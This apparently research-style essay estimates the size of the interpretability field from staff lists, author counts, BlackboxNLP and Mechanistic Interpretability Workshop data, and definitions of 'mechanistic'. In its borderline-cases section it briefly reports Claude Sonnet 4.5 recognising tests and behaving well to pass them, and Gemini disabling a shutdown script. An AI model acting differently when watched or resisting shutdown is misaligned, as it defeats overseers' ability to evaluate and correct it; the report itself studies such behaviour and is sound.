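The method also misses people. Someone on the interpretability team who spent those months on a different project would have no reason to be listed on the paper, and neither would an engineer who maintains tools for the whole team, unless the authors credit that work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* has eight authors, which may be close to the size of the team's core, but a strategy paper need not list everyone who carries out the strategy.

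Combining several papers would capture more of the staff, but also more collaborators from other teams and institutions and more people who had since left. Correcting for this would require knowing each author's employer and team at a particular date, which would take a staff list that made the author count unnecessary. An author count is most useful as a rough check. Here it suggests that Anthropic could put several dozen people on a project that relied partly on interpretability, though they may not all be interpretability researchers.

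### Figures without a source

Some published numbers misreport real ones. *Technical AI Safety Research*, an online reference page, says Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team grew 37% in 2024. The company gave that figure for its whole safety and alignment team, and only for the part of the year up to August. The same page puts Anthropic's interpretability team at about 15 to 25 researchers. This fits the team's 18 members and seven vacancies in June 2024 and may be based on them, so it can't be counted as new evidence.

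No first-hand source has turned up for the claims that Anthropic's interpretability team has 50 people and that the field had about 50 full-time posts worldwide in 2024, so neither should count as evidence. Anthropic's team may well have reached 50 by now, but that is a guess based on how fast it was hiring in 2024. The worldwide figure is harder to believe, because Anthropic's team alone had 18 people in June 2024 and the 2024 compilers estimated that mechanistic interpretability had more than 100 FTEs.

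## The high estimate: authors across machine learning

Staff lists and agenda lists tend to start from people the AI safety community already knows. A count of authors starts from papers instead and gives much larger numbers.

In an 80,000 Hours interview in 2025, the host, Rob Wiblin, said the field had grown in five years from a handful of people to "potentially hundreds". This insider estimate is rough. Wiblin gave it while welcoming Nanda to the show, and neither of them explained where the numbers came from. He also spoke of people "involved" in the work, which is a broader group than those employed to do it.

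If a handful means 5 to 10 people and hundreds means 200 to 500, the field grew by between 82% and 151% a year. The rate is this high partly because the count begins five years before the interview, when the field called "mechanistic interpretability" was little more than one team and its readers. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, date the first use of the term to March 2020, when Chris Olah's team used it for work on image models.

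Interpretability in the wide sense was already much larger. Saphra and Wiegreffe say it picked up between 2015 and 2017, and in 2018 a group of computational linguists started BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks that process language. Over 600 people signed up for the first one, according to *Analyzing and Interpreting* (2019). About as many attended the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop seven years later. Most of those who signed up for BlackboxNLP were probably curious rather than active in the field, but the workshop also received 75 submissions, too many for a handful of people to have written.

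### Why authors outnumber staff

McAleese's interpretability rows include only two university groups. The case for a much larger field is that dozens of others publish on the subject.

Two workshops in 2025 show that the staff list leaves out many people. The programme for the second New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, a one-day regional meeting at Northeastern University in Boston on 22 August, lists 75 posters and 78 different presenters (NEMI, 2025). That is nearly as many as the 82 people McAleese lists outside Anthropic. BlackboxNLP met in Suzhou, China, in November, and its proceedings, *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025), contain 28 full papers by 107 different people.

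Michael Hanna is the only person who both presented at NEMI and wrote one of those 28 papers, so the two events together give 184 people, about 50% more than McAleese's 122. This count leaves out people who co-wrote a NEMI poster but didn't present it. It also leaves out people who wrote BlackboxNLP's 26 extended abstracts or the entries to its shared task, in which several teams attempt the same problem.

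Neither programme gives each author's employer, so it's hard to say exactly how many of the 184 work at universities. A few don't, such as Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who co-wrote one of the BlackboxNLP papers. But all seven organisers of the 2025 workshop listed a university affiliation: the Technion in Israel, Rice and Boston University in the United States, and Tilburg and Groningen in the Netherlands. McAleese's interpretability category has no row for any of these universities.

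Some of the 184 probably shouldn't count. At least four of the full papers only test what models produce, according to their abstracts in *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). Three of these, on biased judgements by models that grade text, ambiguous plural pronouns, and reasoning about obligation and permission, could pass as behavioural interpretability. The fourth uses a theorem prover to check the output of semantic parsers, which translate sentences into logic, and is hard to see as interpretability at all. Leaving out all four papers lowers the total by 16 people, to 168.

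The two events share almost no authors, which also suggests that they draw on different communities, although the distance between Boston and Suzhou may be part of the reason. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that people who identify with mechanistic interpretability rarely attend BlackboxNLP or the main computational-linguistics conferences, despite invitations. One exception is Nanda, who is an author of three of the 35 full papers in *The 7th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2024), including one with nine colleagues on a large release of sparse autoencoders. Still, a count that covers only one of the communities will probably miss most of the other.

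### BlackboxNLP since 2018

BlackboxNLP is useful for measuring growth because it has run under the same name, with much the same subject, since before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. The figures below come from the workshop's own reports, except those for 2019 to 2022, which are counts of the items listed for each volume on the *BlackboxNLP* page of the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational-linguistics papers. Those four figures may each be one too high, because the archive sometimes counts a volume's front matter as a paper.

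| Year | Submissions | Full papers | Extended abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 75 | – | – |
| 2019 | – | 29 | – |
| 2020 | – | 33 | – |
| 2021 | – | 44 | – |
| 2022 | – | 38 | – |
| 2023 | 66 | 29 | 17 |
| 2024 | 91 | 35 | 18 |
| 2025 | 99 | 28 | 26 |

Submissions grew by only 4% a year between 2018 and 2025. They were lower in 2023 than in 2018, then rose by 22% a year over the next two years. Published papers peaked in 2021. The organisers decide how many papers to accept, so the right-hand columns reflect the size of the event more than the size of the field, but the submissions don't suggest that the field is doubling every year.

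BlackboxNLP's slow growth is hard to reconcile with the claim that the academic field is both large and growing very fast. But the workshop may have grown more slowly than the field because researchers now have better places to send their work. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a main computational-linguistics conference first had a track for interpretability and analysis in July 2020, and a main-conference paper usually does more for a career than a workshop paper. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has also competed for the same papers since 2024.

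The 2023 proceedings provide some evidence for this. Besides its own papers, the workshop gave space to interpretability papers from Findings, a companion volume for papers that pass review at the host conference but don't get a place in its main programme. The preface to *BlackboxNLP* (2023) gives their number as 19, though the programme lists 24. Either number is well over half the 29 full papers that the workshop itself published, and it covers only one conference's companion volume. Interpretability papers in the main programme would be additional.

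The number of authors also grew faster than the number of papers. The workshop published 29 full papers in 2023 and 28 in 2025, but the number of different authors rose from 88 to 107, or 10% a year, because the average paper went from 3.1 authors to 3.9. The increase in authors could mean that more people had joined the field, or just that supervisors and collaborators had become more likely to put their names on a paper.

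### A hand count of one conference

A third way to find authors is to search the submissions to a general machine-learning conference. Alice Rigg, who presented two posters at NEMI, did this for ICLR 2025, one of the largest such conferences. She searched for ten terms, including "mechanistic", "interpretable", "feature", "sparse" and "sae" (short for sparse autoencoder), and skimmed about 4,000 titles. She listed the interesting ones in a spreadsheet with their review scores and a rating of how excited she was about each.

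Rigg made the list to help people find good papers, not to measure the field. But she notes that the first 120 or so rows are better than the rest, so she found well over 100 candidates at a single conference. That is more than the 99 submissions BlackboxNLP received in 2025.

She marked 9 of the first 97 entries on her list as not being interpretability, including one on reconstructing what people see from their brain activity and another on recommending music. Words like "feature" and "interpretable" are common throughout machine learning, so an automatic keyword count would have kept many more papers like these. She also labelled 12 of the 97 as reposts, meaning work that had already appeared elsewhere. Reposts don't matter much for a count of people, but anyone who adds up papers from several venues will count them twice.

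The papers a search misses are harder to spot, because they aren't on the list. The BlackboxNLP titles allow a rough test, because the organisers of that interpretability workshop had already judged the papers relevant. Only 5 of the 28 titles from 2025 contain any of Rigg's ten terms. The search would miss "Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons" and "On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models", though both are plainly about what happens inside a model. She still had three terms to search, "grokking", "manifold" and "explainability", but they wouldn't have found any of the other 23 papers.

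The test is harsh, because authors who write for an interpretability workshop don't need to name the subject in the title. Rigg also evidently found papers in other ways, since her list includes titles such as "Task Vectors are Cross-Modal" that contain none of her terms. Searching abstracts would work better than searching titles. Even so, title keywords seem to miss more papers than they wrongly include, so a count based on them is more likely to be too low than too high.

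### From papers to people

To turn papers into people, one needs the average number of authors on a paper and the average number of papers each author writes in the period:

people = papers × authors per paper ÷ papers per author

For the 28 BlackboxNLP papers, this gives 28 × 3.89 ÷ 1.02 = 107. The divisor is close to 1 because few people have two papers at one small workshop. It grows as the count includes more venues. The poster on hidden breakthroughs in language-model training at NEMI, for instance, has almost the same title as an ICLR submission on Rigg's list, and Hanna presented the same software library at NEMI and BlackboxNLP. BlackboxNLP (2026) allows this overlap by letting authors submit a paper to another venue at the same time if that venue also permits it.

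A further step is needed to compare the result with a staff count, because most authors don't spend all their time on interpretability. One simple approach is to treat first authors separately from the rest:

FTEs = first authors × their share of time + other authors × their share of time

As an example, suppose Rigg's list has 120 entries and 9% of them are not about interpretability, which leaves about 110 papers. Suppose also that these papers average 3.9 authors each, as at BlackboxNLP, that the average author is on 1.2 of them, and that nobody is first author on more than one. In the low case, first authors spend half their time on interpretability and the others spend a tenth. In the high case, first authors spend all their time on it and the others spend a quarter.

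The second column extends this to a whole year of papers, on the assumptions that all venues together have three times as many distinct papers as Rigg's list, that the average author is on 1.5 of them, and that the average first author leads 1.2. The factor of three is a guess.

| | ICLR list | All venues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 110 | 330 |
| Different authors | 360 | 860 |
| Different first authors | 110 | 275 |
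| FTEs, low case | 80 | 200 |
| FTEs, high case | 170 | 420 |

The same 330 papers give 860 people or 200 FTEs. The first number is seven times McAleese's staff count of 122, while the second is only 1.6 times as large. Most of the gap between the high and low estimates therefore comes from the many co-authors who spend a few hours a week on the subject. Even the high case of 420 FTEs is about three and a half times the staff count.

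These FTE figures are similar to the several hundred suggested by the agenda counts, but they can't confirm that estimate because they are proportional to the number of papers, which is a guess. The shares of time are also guesses. A professor with ten students may spend half an hour a week on each paper, and a student may spend two years on one.

The count also depends on the period. The full papers at BlackboxNLP from 2023 to 2025 have 306 different authors, nearly three times as many as in 2025 alone, and just 12 of them had papers in more than one of the three years. The figure of 306 covers everyone who published a full paper there over three years, so it doesn't measure the size of the workshop's community at any one time. But authors who don't return to one small workshop may still be in the field. Yonatan Belinkov, for example, helped organise all three editions and has no full paper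 in any of them.

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then catching a second sample and counting how many have marks. If 125 people wrote full papers for BlackboxNLP in 2024, 107 did in 2025, and 4 did in both years, the same method gives an estimated pool of 125 × 107 ÷ 4, or about 3,300 potential authors. The other two pairs of years give about 1,800 and 1,600.

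These numbers are not a reliable measure of the field's size. Only four people appeared in both samples, and four more would have halved the estimate. The method also assumes that nobody enters or leaves the pool between samples, so student turnover makes the pool look larger than it is. Some people submit far more regularly than others, which makes it look smaller. Still, the estimates suggest that BlackboxNLP draws on a pool many times larger than its number of authors in any one year, and that most people in the pool write for it only occasionally.

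### Has interpretability's share of machine learning risen?

Machine learning is also growing quickly, so an increase in interpretability authors doesn't necessarily mean researchers have become more interested in interpretability. If interpretability grows at a rate g and machine learning at a rate m, interpretability's share of the field changes by a factor of (1 + g) / (1 + m) each year. If machine learning grew 30% a year, BlackboxNLP's recent 22% growth in submissions would mean a share that shrinks by about 6% a year.

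The rise in workshop proposals at ICML is one recent sign of the wider growth. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, report that proposals rose from about 150 to 247 in a year, an increase of 65%. They accepted 44, including the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which ICML also hosted in 2024.

Proposals are a weak substitute for paper submissions, because a few fashionable topics can drive them up. At least 60 of the 247 had some variation of "agentic AI" in the title, and Neu and Paquette note that many of these overlapped in their aims and invited speakers. Excluding them leaves at most 187, about 25% more than the total for the year before. This somewhat understates growth in other topics, since some of the 2025 proposals were presumably about agents too, but it suggests that growth outside agents was a good deal slower than 65%.

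Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop grew 137% a year, faster than either figure, so mechanistic interpretability's share of machine-learning research has probably grown since 2024. It's much less clear that the share for interpretability as a whole has grown, because BlackboxNLP's submissions rose only 9% between 2024 and 2025, and some of the new mechanistic papers may come from people who would once have sent similar work to BlackboxNLP and called it analysis or probing.

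## Who counts as an interpretability researcher

A researcher who once called her work probing may now call it mechanistic interpretability. Some counts would then add her, even though her work hasn't changed. Whether they should include her depends on what "mechanistic" means, and people in the field use the word in at least four ways.

### Four senses of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two technical senses, which concern the research itself, and two cultural senses, which concern the people who do it.

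In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds a causal mechanism inside the network that explains at least part of how an input becomes an output. One example is a 2022 paper on induction heads. A language model that reads "ABABA" can predict "B" because some of its attention heads, components that look back over earlier text, search for a previous "A", while others attend to whatever came after it. This sense excludes behavioural tests and studies that only find a correlation between activations and a concept, as many probing studies do.

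Some researchers want an even stricter definition, under which only a complete causal path from input to output would qualify. That would exclude the induction-heads paper, which explains one part of the path. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable, among other conditions, and so leaves out concept-based work. Definitions like these may help researchers be precise, but they are impractical for a headcount because someone would have to read every paper to apply them.

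The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals, including work on probes and sparse autoencoders but not behavioural tests. The choice between the two technical senses could change the count a lot, because Arb Research estimated that 50–100 FTEs worked on sparse autoencoders in 2025. Smith and colleagues think these tools make too many errors to count as reverse engineering, and that they reveal a network's representations rather than its mechanisms.

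In the narrow cultural sense, research is mechanistic if it comes from the community that grew up around Chris Olah's team and the AI safety movement. This includes Anthropic's papers on circuits but excludes ROME, a 2022 paper on editing language models, at least according to a guide that Nanda wrote that year. Nanda credited ROME with activation patching, which means replacing some of a model's activations to see what changes. He classed the technique as mechanistic, but not the paper. Jacob Andreas, a researcher whom Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, suspected that the distinction was mainly about the authors' social networks.

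The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models. It includes nearly everything at BlackboxNLP, even the behavioural work, and excludes only papers that don't interpret a model, such as the one that used a theorem prover to check semantic parsers.

McAleese's list of safety organisations is closest to the narrow cultural sense of the term, while a count of authors across machine learning is closest to the broad sense. Much of the gap between the low and high estimates therefore comes from disagreement about whose work counts as interpretability.

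### The complaint about overlooked work

Casper (2023), in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, complained that interpretability researchers in the safety community pay too little attention to work outside it. In a survey of interpretability he had recently co-written, only 4 of the 21 subsections covered work that came in significant part from the safety community, and only one covered circuits, the community's most popular approach.

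This doesn't measure the number of people, since one topic may have five researchers and another five hundred, and whoever writes a survey decides how to divide the field into topics. The community has also grown since. But this suggests that a list that started from safety organisations in 2022 would have missed most of the field's topics. Casper also described the community as a small number of places with close personal ties, which makes it much easier to list than the rest of the field and may be one reason people keep counting it.

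His best example concerns the many neurons that are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated concepts. Olah's team called such neurons "polysemantic", while academics had been studying much the same problem under the name "entanglement" since at least 2012. Anyone who searches for only one of these terms will find only one of the groups. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, made a similar complaint in 2023 about a paper that ignored about five years of earlier work.

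One of Casper's readers thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for some of his examples, and another argued that reframing an old idea can be valuable in itself. Neither objection affects a headcount, because the person who first finds a result and the person who rediscovers it are both researchers.

A better reply is that the two groups have different goals. Bereska and Gavves say that mechanistic interpretability stands out for its ambition to reverse engineer networks completely and for its strong safety motive. The groups' methods also differed at first. Olah chose the term "mechanistic interpretability" to separate his team's work on image models from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. But Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that when the mechanistic interpretability community moved to language models, it continued work that computational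 linguists were already doing. It has since adopted a form of saliency too.

The ambition no longer separates the groups well either. Google DeepMind's team has given it up, while *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends it and argues that the field has made plenty of progress towards finding simple, faithful circuits. A count that required this ambition would now leave out many of the people Bereska and Gavves had in mind. The safety motive separates the groups more clearly, but outsiders can't observe it, and two people with different motives may run the same experiment.

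### The borderline cases

Employers are a poor guide to who does this work. Of the first 25 authors on the review by Sharkey and colleagues, at most nine gave an affiliation matching one of the ten groups in McAleese's interpretability category. Of the other 16, six worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, two at Google DeepMind, and eight elsewhere, including one at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at MATS, a training programme. McAleese's one-category rule can leave such people out of his interpretability figure. The affiliations date from January 2025, and a few authors may have changed jobs before his count that September.

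Doctoral students are the largest group that is hard to classify. Casper was a doctoral student working on two subjects, "adversaries and interpretability", when Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast. Leaving out all students would miss a lot of interpretability research, but counting each as full-time would overstate the amount, because many also split their time between subjects.

Engineers who also do research, as at Anthropic, clearly belong in the count, but it's less obvious whether to include engineers who build tools for others. In the comments on the call for papers for the 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, the developer of a program for inspecting a network's internals asked whether a paper about the program, which he thought was "not directly research on mechanistic interpretability", would be appropriate. He was told that it sounded like a fairly good fit if the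 paper could show why interpretability researchers in particular would want the tool. That is a sensible test for engineers as well. It would include someone who writes software for recording activations, but not someone who keeps a company's general computing cluster running.

Another group uses probes in other safety work or steers models by changing their activations. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found a misalignment rate of 0%, but the model had recognised the tests and was behaving well to pass them. Lindsey's team of five measured how the model's activations differed between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Smith and colleagues class this as work with internals but not as interpretability, because the main purpose was to control the model.

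They also give an example of the reverse. To find out why Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, Google DeepMind's researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they reworded the prompt to give shutdown priority, the model always complied. The project aimed to understand the model, but nobody looked at its internals. A rule that requires both internals and understanding would exclude both projects, though interpretability researchers carried them out. It seems fairer to judge people by a year's work than by one project. Studying why a probe fails counts as research, but someone who only runs a finished probe to catch misuse is a user of interpretability.

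Including part-time and unpaid researchers can raise a headcount much more than a count of full-time equivalents (FTEs). In 2023 Gavin listed about 12 FTEs and 50 part-time volunteers at EleutherAI. If each volunteer gave four hours of a 40-hour week, the 50 would add only 5 FTEs, so EleutherAI could be counted as about 62 people or 17 FTEs. Counts based on older academic papers can also easily miss independent researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that until mid-2023 the mechanistic community shared most of its research on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some of the growth in academic authors since then may come from people who were already doing this research and have started to publish it formally.

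Product companies mix research with other work. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes the company's scientific aim, to work out how neural networks represent information, and its engineering aim, to build tools for designing AI systems intentionally. The count should include Goodfire staff who develop or test methods, but not its sales staff or customers who use its tools without studying them.

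### How a new label moves the count

Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability in 2025 shows how a team can move in or out of the field without anyone changing jobs. Smith and colleagues said their new approach was broader than mechanistic interpretability, and they didn't much care what anyone called the team. They had previously limited themselves to work that used a model's internals (mechanistic) in order to understand the model (interpretability). They now include work that meets either criterion.

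Suppose that M people work with models' internals, U people try to understand models, and B people do both. The count is B under the "and" rule and M + U − B under the "or" rule. In an imaginary team of eight, five people do both, two use internals only to steer models, and one studies only models' written reasoning. Then M is 7, U is 6 and B is 5, so moving from the old scope to the new one raises the count from 5 to 7 + 6 − 5 = 8, a 60% increase, although the team has hired no one.

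Smith and colleagues used the "or" rule to choose their own projects, not to count researchers. Applying it to all AI research would count a great many people who have never thought of themselves as interpretability researchers, because reading a model's written reasoning is an easy way to study the model.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team asks which work interpretability researchers are especially well placed to do, "a much broader question" than whether the work is interpretability. This can lead people to apply the label to the researcher instead of the project. If a member of his team switches to studying models from the outside, people will probably still consider them an interpretability researcher, though they may not use that label for a safety researcher who has always studied models that way.

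People who compile lists also create new labels. In 2025, Arb Research's review gave pragmatic interpretability its own entry, for people who apply light tools such as steering and probing to concrete safety problems. Some of them were probably doing similar work the year before, when the review had no such entry.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has also widened its scope, though less abruptly than its 2025 announcements suggest. Its 2024 call already invited work that wasn't "traditional" mechanistic interpretability, as well as software, datasets, negative results and position pieces. In July 2025, the workshop asked for papers that help researchers use a network's internal states to understand it (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). A month later, its *Reminder* (2025) advertised an "Expanded Scope" that covered any work that helps people understand models, "even in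 unconventional ways", and explicitly welcomed replications, critiques and educational materials. The description of this scope didn't mention internals or mechanisms. The main change in 2025 was that work no longer needed a connection to a model's internals. That could have let in some behavioural work, but the calls don't show how many authors submitted it.

Academics also have reasons to adopt the label. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2025) lists mechanistic interpretability among its topics, along with older ones such as saliency and probing. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the mechanistic community has energy and money, including millions of dollars in grants from effective altruist charities, and that students are keen to work on the subject. A professor who wants students and grants therefore has good reason to call her work mechanistic, if it fits at least one of the four senses.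 If the safety community loses interest, the label may become less useful and the count may fall, even if most of the academics continue the same research.

### One laboratory, four counts

Imagine a university laboratory of ten people that describes itself as a language-technology group. Four rules give four different totals:

- **Employer:** count everyone at an organisation whose main subject is interpretability, and nobody elsewhere.
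- **Mechanism:** count people whose main project tests a causal mechanism inside a network.
- **Author:** count anyone named on an interpretability paper in the past year.
- **FTE:** add up the share of a full working week that each person spends on interpretability in the wide sense.

| Person and work | Employer | Mechanism | Author | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, who supervises every project | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
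| Postdoctoral researcher, who traces circuits for arithmetic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Doctoral student, who traces circuits but hasn't published yet | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Doctoral student, who trains probes for grammar | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Doctoral student in translation, who helped with one interpretability paper | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Doctoral student, who steers models away from harmful answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
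| Engineer, who maintains software for recording activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unpaid master's student, who co-wrote a paper one day a week | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Visitor from a software company, who tests explanations one day a week | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Doctoral student in speech recognition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0** | **2** | **6** | **3.9** |

The employer rule gives zero because the laboratory's main subject is language technology. If the laboratory renamed itself an interpretability group, the total would rise to ten, including the student who works on speech. This rule suits a funder who wants to track specialist organisations from year to year, but it is a bad way to measure academic work.

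Only two people pass the mechanism rule, because the probes find correlations and everyone else either supports the research or works on something different. This is the right rule for counting the people who are still trying to reverse engineer networks.

The author rule gives a count of six. It leaves out the engineer and the student who hasn't published, who together do a third of the laboratory's interpretability work, and includes the translation student, who did very little. Conference organisers could use the rule to estimate how many people might submit or review papers, and employers could use it to find people with some experience of the subject.

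The student who steers models isn't counted under any of the four rules, because he aims to control them. Under Google DeepMind's "or" scope, he and everyone else except the student in speech recognition would count, for a total of nine.

The 3.9 FTE figure is the best one for judging how neglected interpretability is, because it measures how much work the laboratory actually does. An outsider who has to guess what share of their time people spend on interpretability should publish those guesses along with the number of authors, so that readers can replace the guesses with better ones.

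## What the rise in workshop submissions measures

Any count based on papers can overstate growth if the same people now write more of them, or if AI systems write them for people who do little research. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop is a good place to look for both effects because its submissions have grown very fast, and in 2026 its three programme chairs analysed who had sent them and how much of the text seemed to be machine-written.

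### Three editions

The deadlines in the table come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) and, for the two later editions, from the workshop's newsletters.

| Edition | Deadline | Submissions | Annual growth rate since the last edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 29 May 2024 | 143 | – |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 22 August 2025 | 320 | 92% |
| ICML 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 801 | 264% |

If submissions rise from N₁ to N₂ in d days, the annual growth rate is (N₂ / N₁)^(365/d) − 1. The second deadline was 450 days after the first, and the third was 259 days after the second. Over all 709 days, submissions grew 143% a year, slightly more than the 137% calculated by treating the period as two full years.

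For the second step, the gap between deadlines is better to use than the gap between events, because authors work towards the deadline. The 2025 and 2026 events were only about seven months apart, and using that gap would give growth of about 380% a year.

Growth seems to have sped up a great deal, but this depends on the number of submissions to the 2025 edition. If that edition had received 80 more papers, the growth rates before and after it would have been 130% and 166%. The overall rate from the first edition to the last is more trustworthy than either of the separate rates, partly because those two editions had the same host conference and deadlines at the same time of year.

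Part of the rise reflects the growth of machine learning in general. Submissions to ICML itself rose about 2.5-fold, from 9,473 in 2024 (forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*) to 23,918 in 2026 (Heidelberg University, *ICML 2026*, 2026). The workshop's submissions rose 5.6-fold. The chairs point out that two more doublings would bring the workshop to about 3,200 submissions, roughly as many as ICLR received in 2022.

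The attendance figure is less useful. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that over 600 people came in 2025. Even if the workshop had accepted all 320 submissions and each had a different presenter, at least 280 people would have attended without presenting. In 2024, anyone registered for ICML's workshops could attend without signing up separately, and the organisers welcomed people with no research experience.

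### Whether the same people are writing more

Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (about 192 papers). They account for 179 of the 658 extra submissions, or 27%. Excluding single-author papers, submissions rose from 130 to 609, a 4.7-fold increase instead of 5.6-fold.

Leaving out all solo papers probably corrects too much, because many of their authors may be new to the field. If solo papers had stayed at 9% of the total, there would have been about 72 in 2026. Only the other 120 or so reflect a shift towards working alone.

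Single-author papers have also increased at other venues. Someone who helps to run *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) said that the journal's single-author papers had increased 13-fold in one year. The workshop's increased much more slowly, about 15-fold in two years, or roughly fourfold a year. Because TMLR covers all of machine learning, the cause is unlikely to be specific to interpretability. AI tools are a likely cause, since a researcher who once needed a colleague to write code or run experiments can now often work alone.

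TMLR responded by giving each author an annual budget. A solo paper uses half of its author's budget, while a paper with nine authors uses a ninth of each person's, so someone can submit two solo papers a year or nine with eight co-authors each. Active reviewers and editors get twice the budget. A limit like this also makes the number of papers a better guide to the number of people writing them. If the workshop had adopted it, 192 solo papers would have needed at least 96 authors, or 48 if they had all qualified for the double budget.

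According to the chairs, the share of papers whose first author also led another paper at the workshop that year rose from about 6% in 2024 to 19% in 2026, when one person was first author on six. ICML has complained of a similar problem at its main conference, where some authors submit many papers with small variations on one theme. It calls these "thinly sliced contributions" and now treats an author's other submissions to the conference as prior work.

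These shares are enough to put bounds on the number of different first authors:

first authors = papers by people who led only one + people who led several

In 2024, about nine of the 143 papers (6%) had a first author with more than one paper. Those nine came from between one and four people. The other 134 each had a different first author, so there were between 135 and 138 first authors in total.

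In 2026, about 152 of the 801 papers (19%) had a first author who led more than one, and the other 649 each had a different first author. The 152 papers came from 76 people if each sent two, or 26 if each sent six, the most anyone sent. There were therefore between 675 and 725 first authors in total. The true figure is probably near the top of this range, because the chairs mention only one person with six papers and most repeat authors probably sent two or three. The published percentages are rounded, so each bound could be off by a few people.

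The number of different first authors therefore rose between 4.9-fold and 5.4-fold, while the number of papers rose 5.6-fold. Repeat authors became much more common, but they account for very little of the growth in papers.

However, the number of first authors can rise without anyone joining the field. If four colleagues wrote one paper together in 2024, then used AI tools to write one each in 2026, the number of first authors would rise from one to four, with the same four people doing the research. To see how much this could matter, we can remove all the solo papers and assume that all 152 papers by repeat authors were joint papers, with six papers each. That leaves 609 − 152 = 457 people who led one joint paper and 26 who led several, or 483 in all, compared with at most 130 in 2024.

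| Measure | 2024 | 2026 | Increase | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 143 | 801 | 5.6-fold | 143% |
| Submissions with more than one author | 130 | 609 | 4.7-fold | 121% |
| Different first authors | 135–138 | 675–725 | 4.9- to 5.4-fold | 126–138% |
| First authors of joint papers, lowest case | 130 | 483 | 3.7-fold | 97% |

Even on the least favourable assumptions, the number of people leading a joint paper nearly doubled each year. Some researchers certainly send three papers where they used to send one, but there are too few of them to produce a rise of this size.

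### How much of the text is machine-written

It is harder to tell whether all these first authors are researchers. Anyone can now ask an AI agent to run some experiments and write them up, and the result will look roughly like a conference paper. Someone who did this once would count as a new first author in every row of the table.

The chairs suspected that many submissions were of this kind. Although they know the subject well, they often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. Reviewers also complained about having to spend time on such papers.

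The chairs used automatic checks to screen all 801 submissions for abstracts that seemed heavily machine-written and for invented references. One of the chairs then read each flagged paper. They rejected 59 papers (7%) without review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the invented references were especially bad. Even if each of those papers had a different first author who submitted nothing else, removing them would leave at least 616 first authors, about 4.5 times the number in 2024.

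The chairs later ran every paper and review from the workshop through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a language model wrote a piece of text. They used the same version and thresholds that NeurIPS (2026) had used to enforce a rule that position papers, which argue for a view, must be substantially written by people. Pangram splits a document into chunks of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each chunk contains machine-written text, and flags chunks with a probability above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its chunks that are flagged.

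Scores at the workshop rose between editions. Over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the organisers picked as the best, had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged. Scores were higher in each lower tier and highest among rejected papers, and heavily flagged papers were much less likely to be accepted.

This is partly circular for the 59 papers rejected without review, because the chairs had used Pangram to find some of them. That problem doesn't affect the papers that went to reviewers. Reviewers may have marked some papers down for sounding like a chatbot, but they also had good reason to reject papers that made no sense.

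Solo papers and papers by repeat first authors were both more heavily machine-written than average. This suggests that these two groups, which the calculations above exclude, contain more than their share of low-effort work, and that excluding them is a reasonable but crude test.

### What a text detector can show

A high score means that much of the prose resembles a language model's output. It doesn't show who had the idea or ran the experiments. A doctoral student who spends a year tracing circuits and then asks a chatbot to write the paper could score 100%, while someone who gives the whole project to an agent and rewrites the result by hand might score close to zero. A headcount should include the student and perhaps leave out the other person, even though the student's score could be much higher.

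The chairs think writing help is especially valuable to researchers whose first language isn't English. If mechanistic interpretability is attracting more people from non-English-speaking countries, some of the increase in machine-written text may come from real new researchers.

The score is also easy to misread. NeurIPS explains that 100% means every chunk contains some text that seems machine-written, not necessarily that a machine wrote the whole paper. The score therefore depends heavily on the size of the chunks. With the default size, 42.7% of the 2026 position papers scored at least 90%, but only 12.7% did when the NeurIPS chairs cut the chunks to about 100 words.

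Smaller chunks also miss more machine-written text, so their results aren't necessarily more accurate. The NeurIPS chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers and tested Pangram on them. With the default chunks, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word chunks, seven scored at least 90% and none reached 100%. With 50-word chunks, none reached 90%. The true share of heavily machine-written position papers was probably between the two figures.

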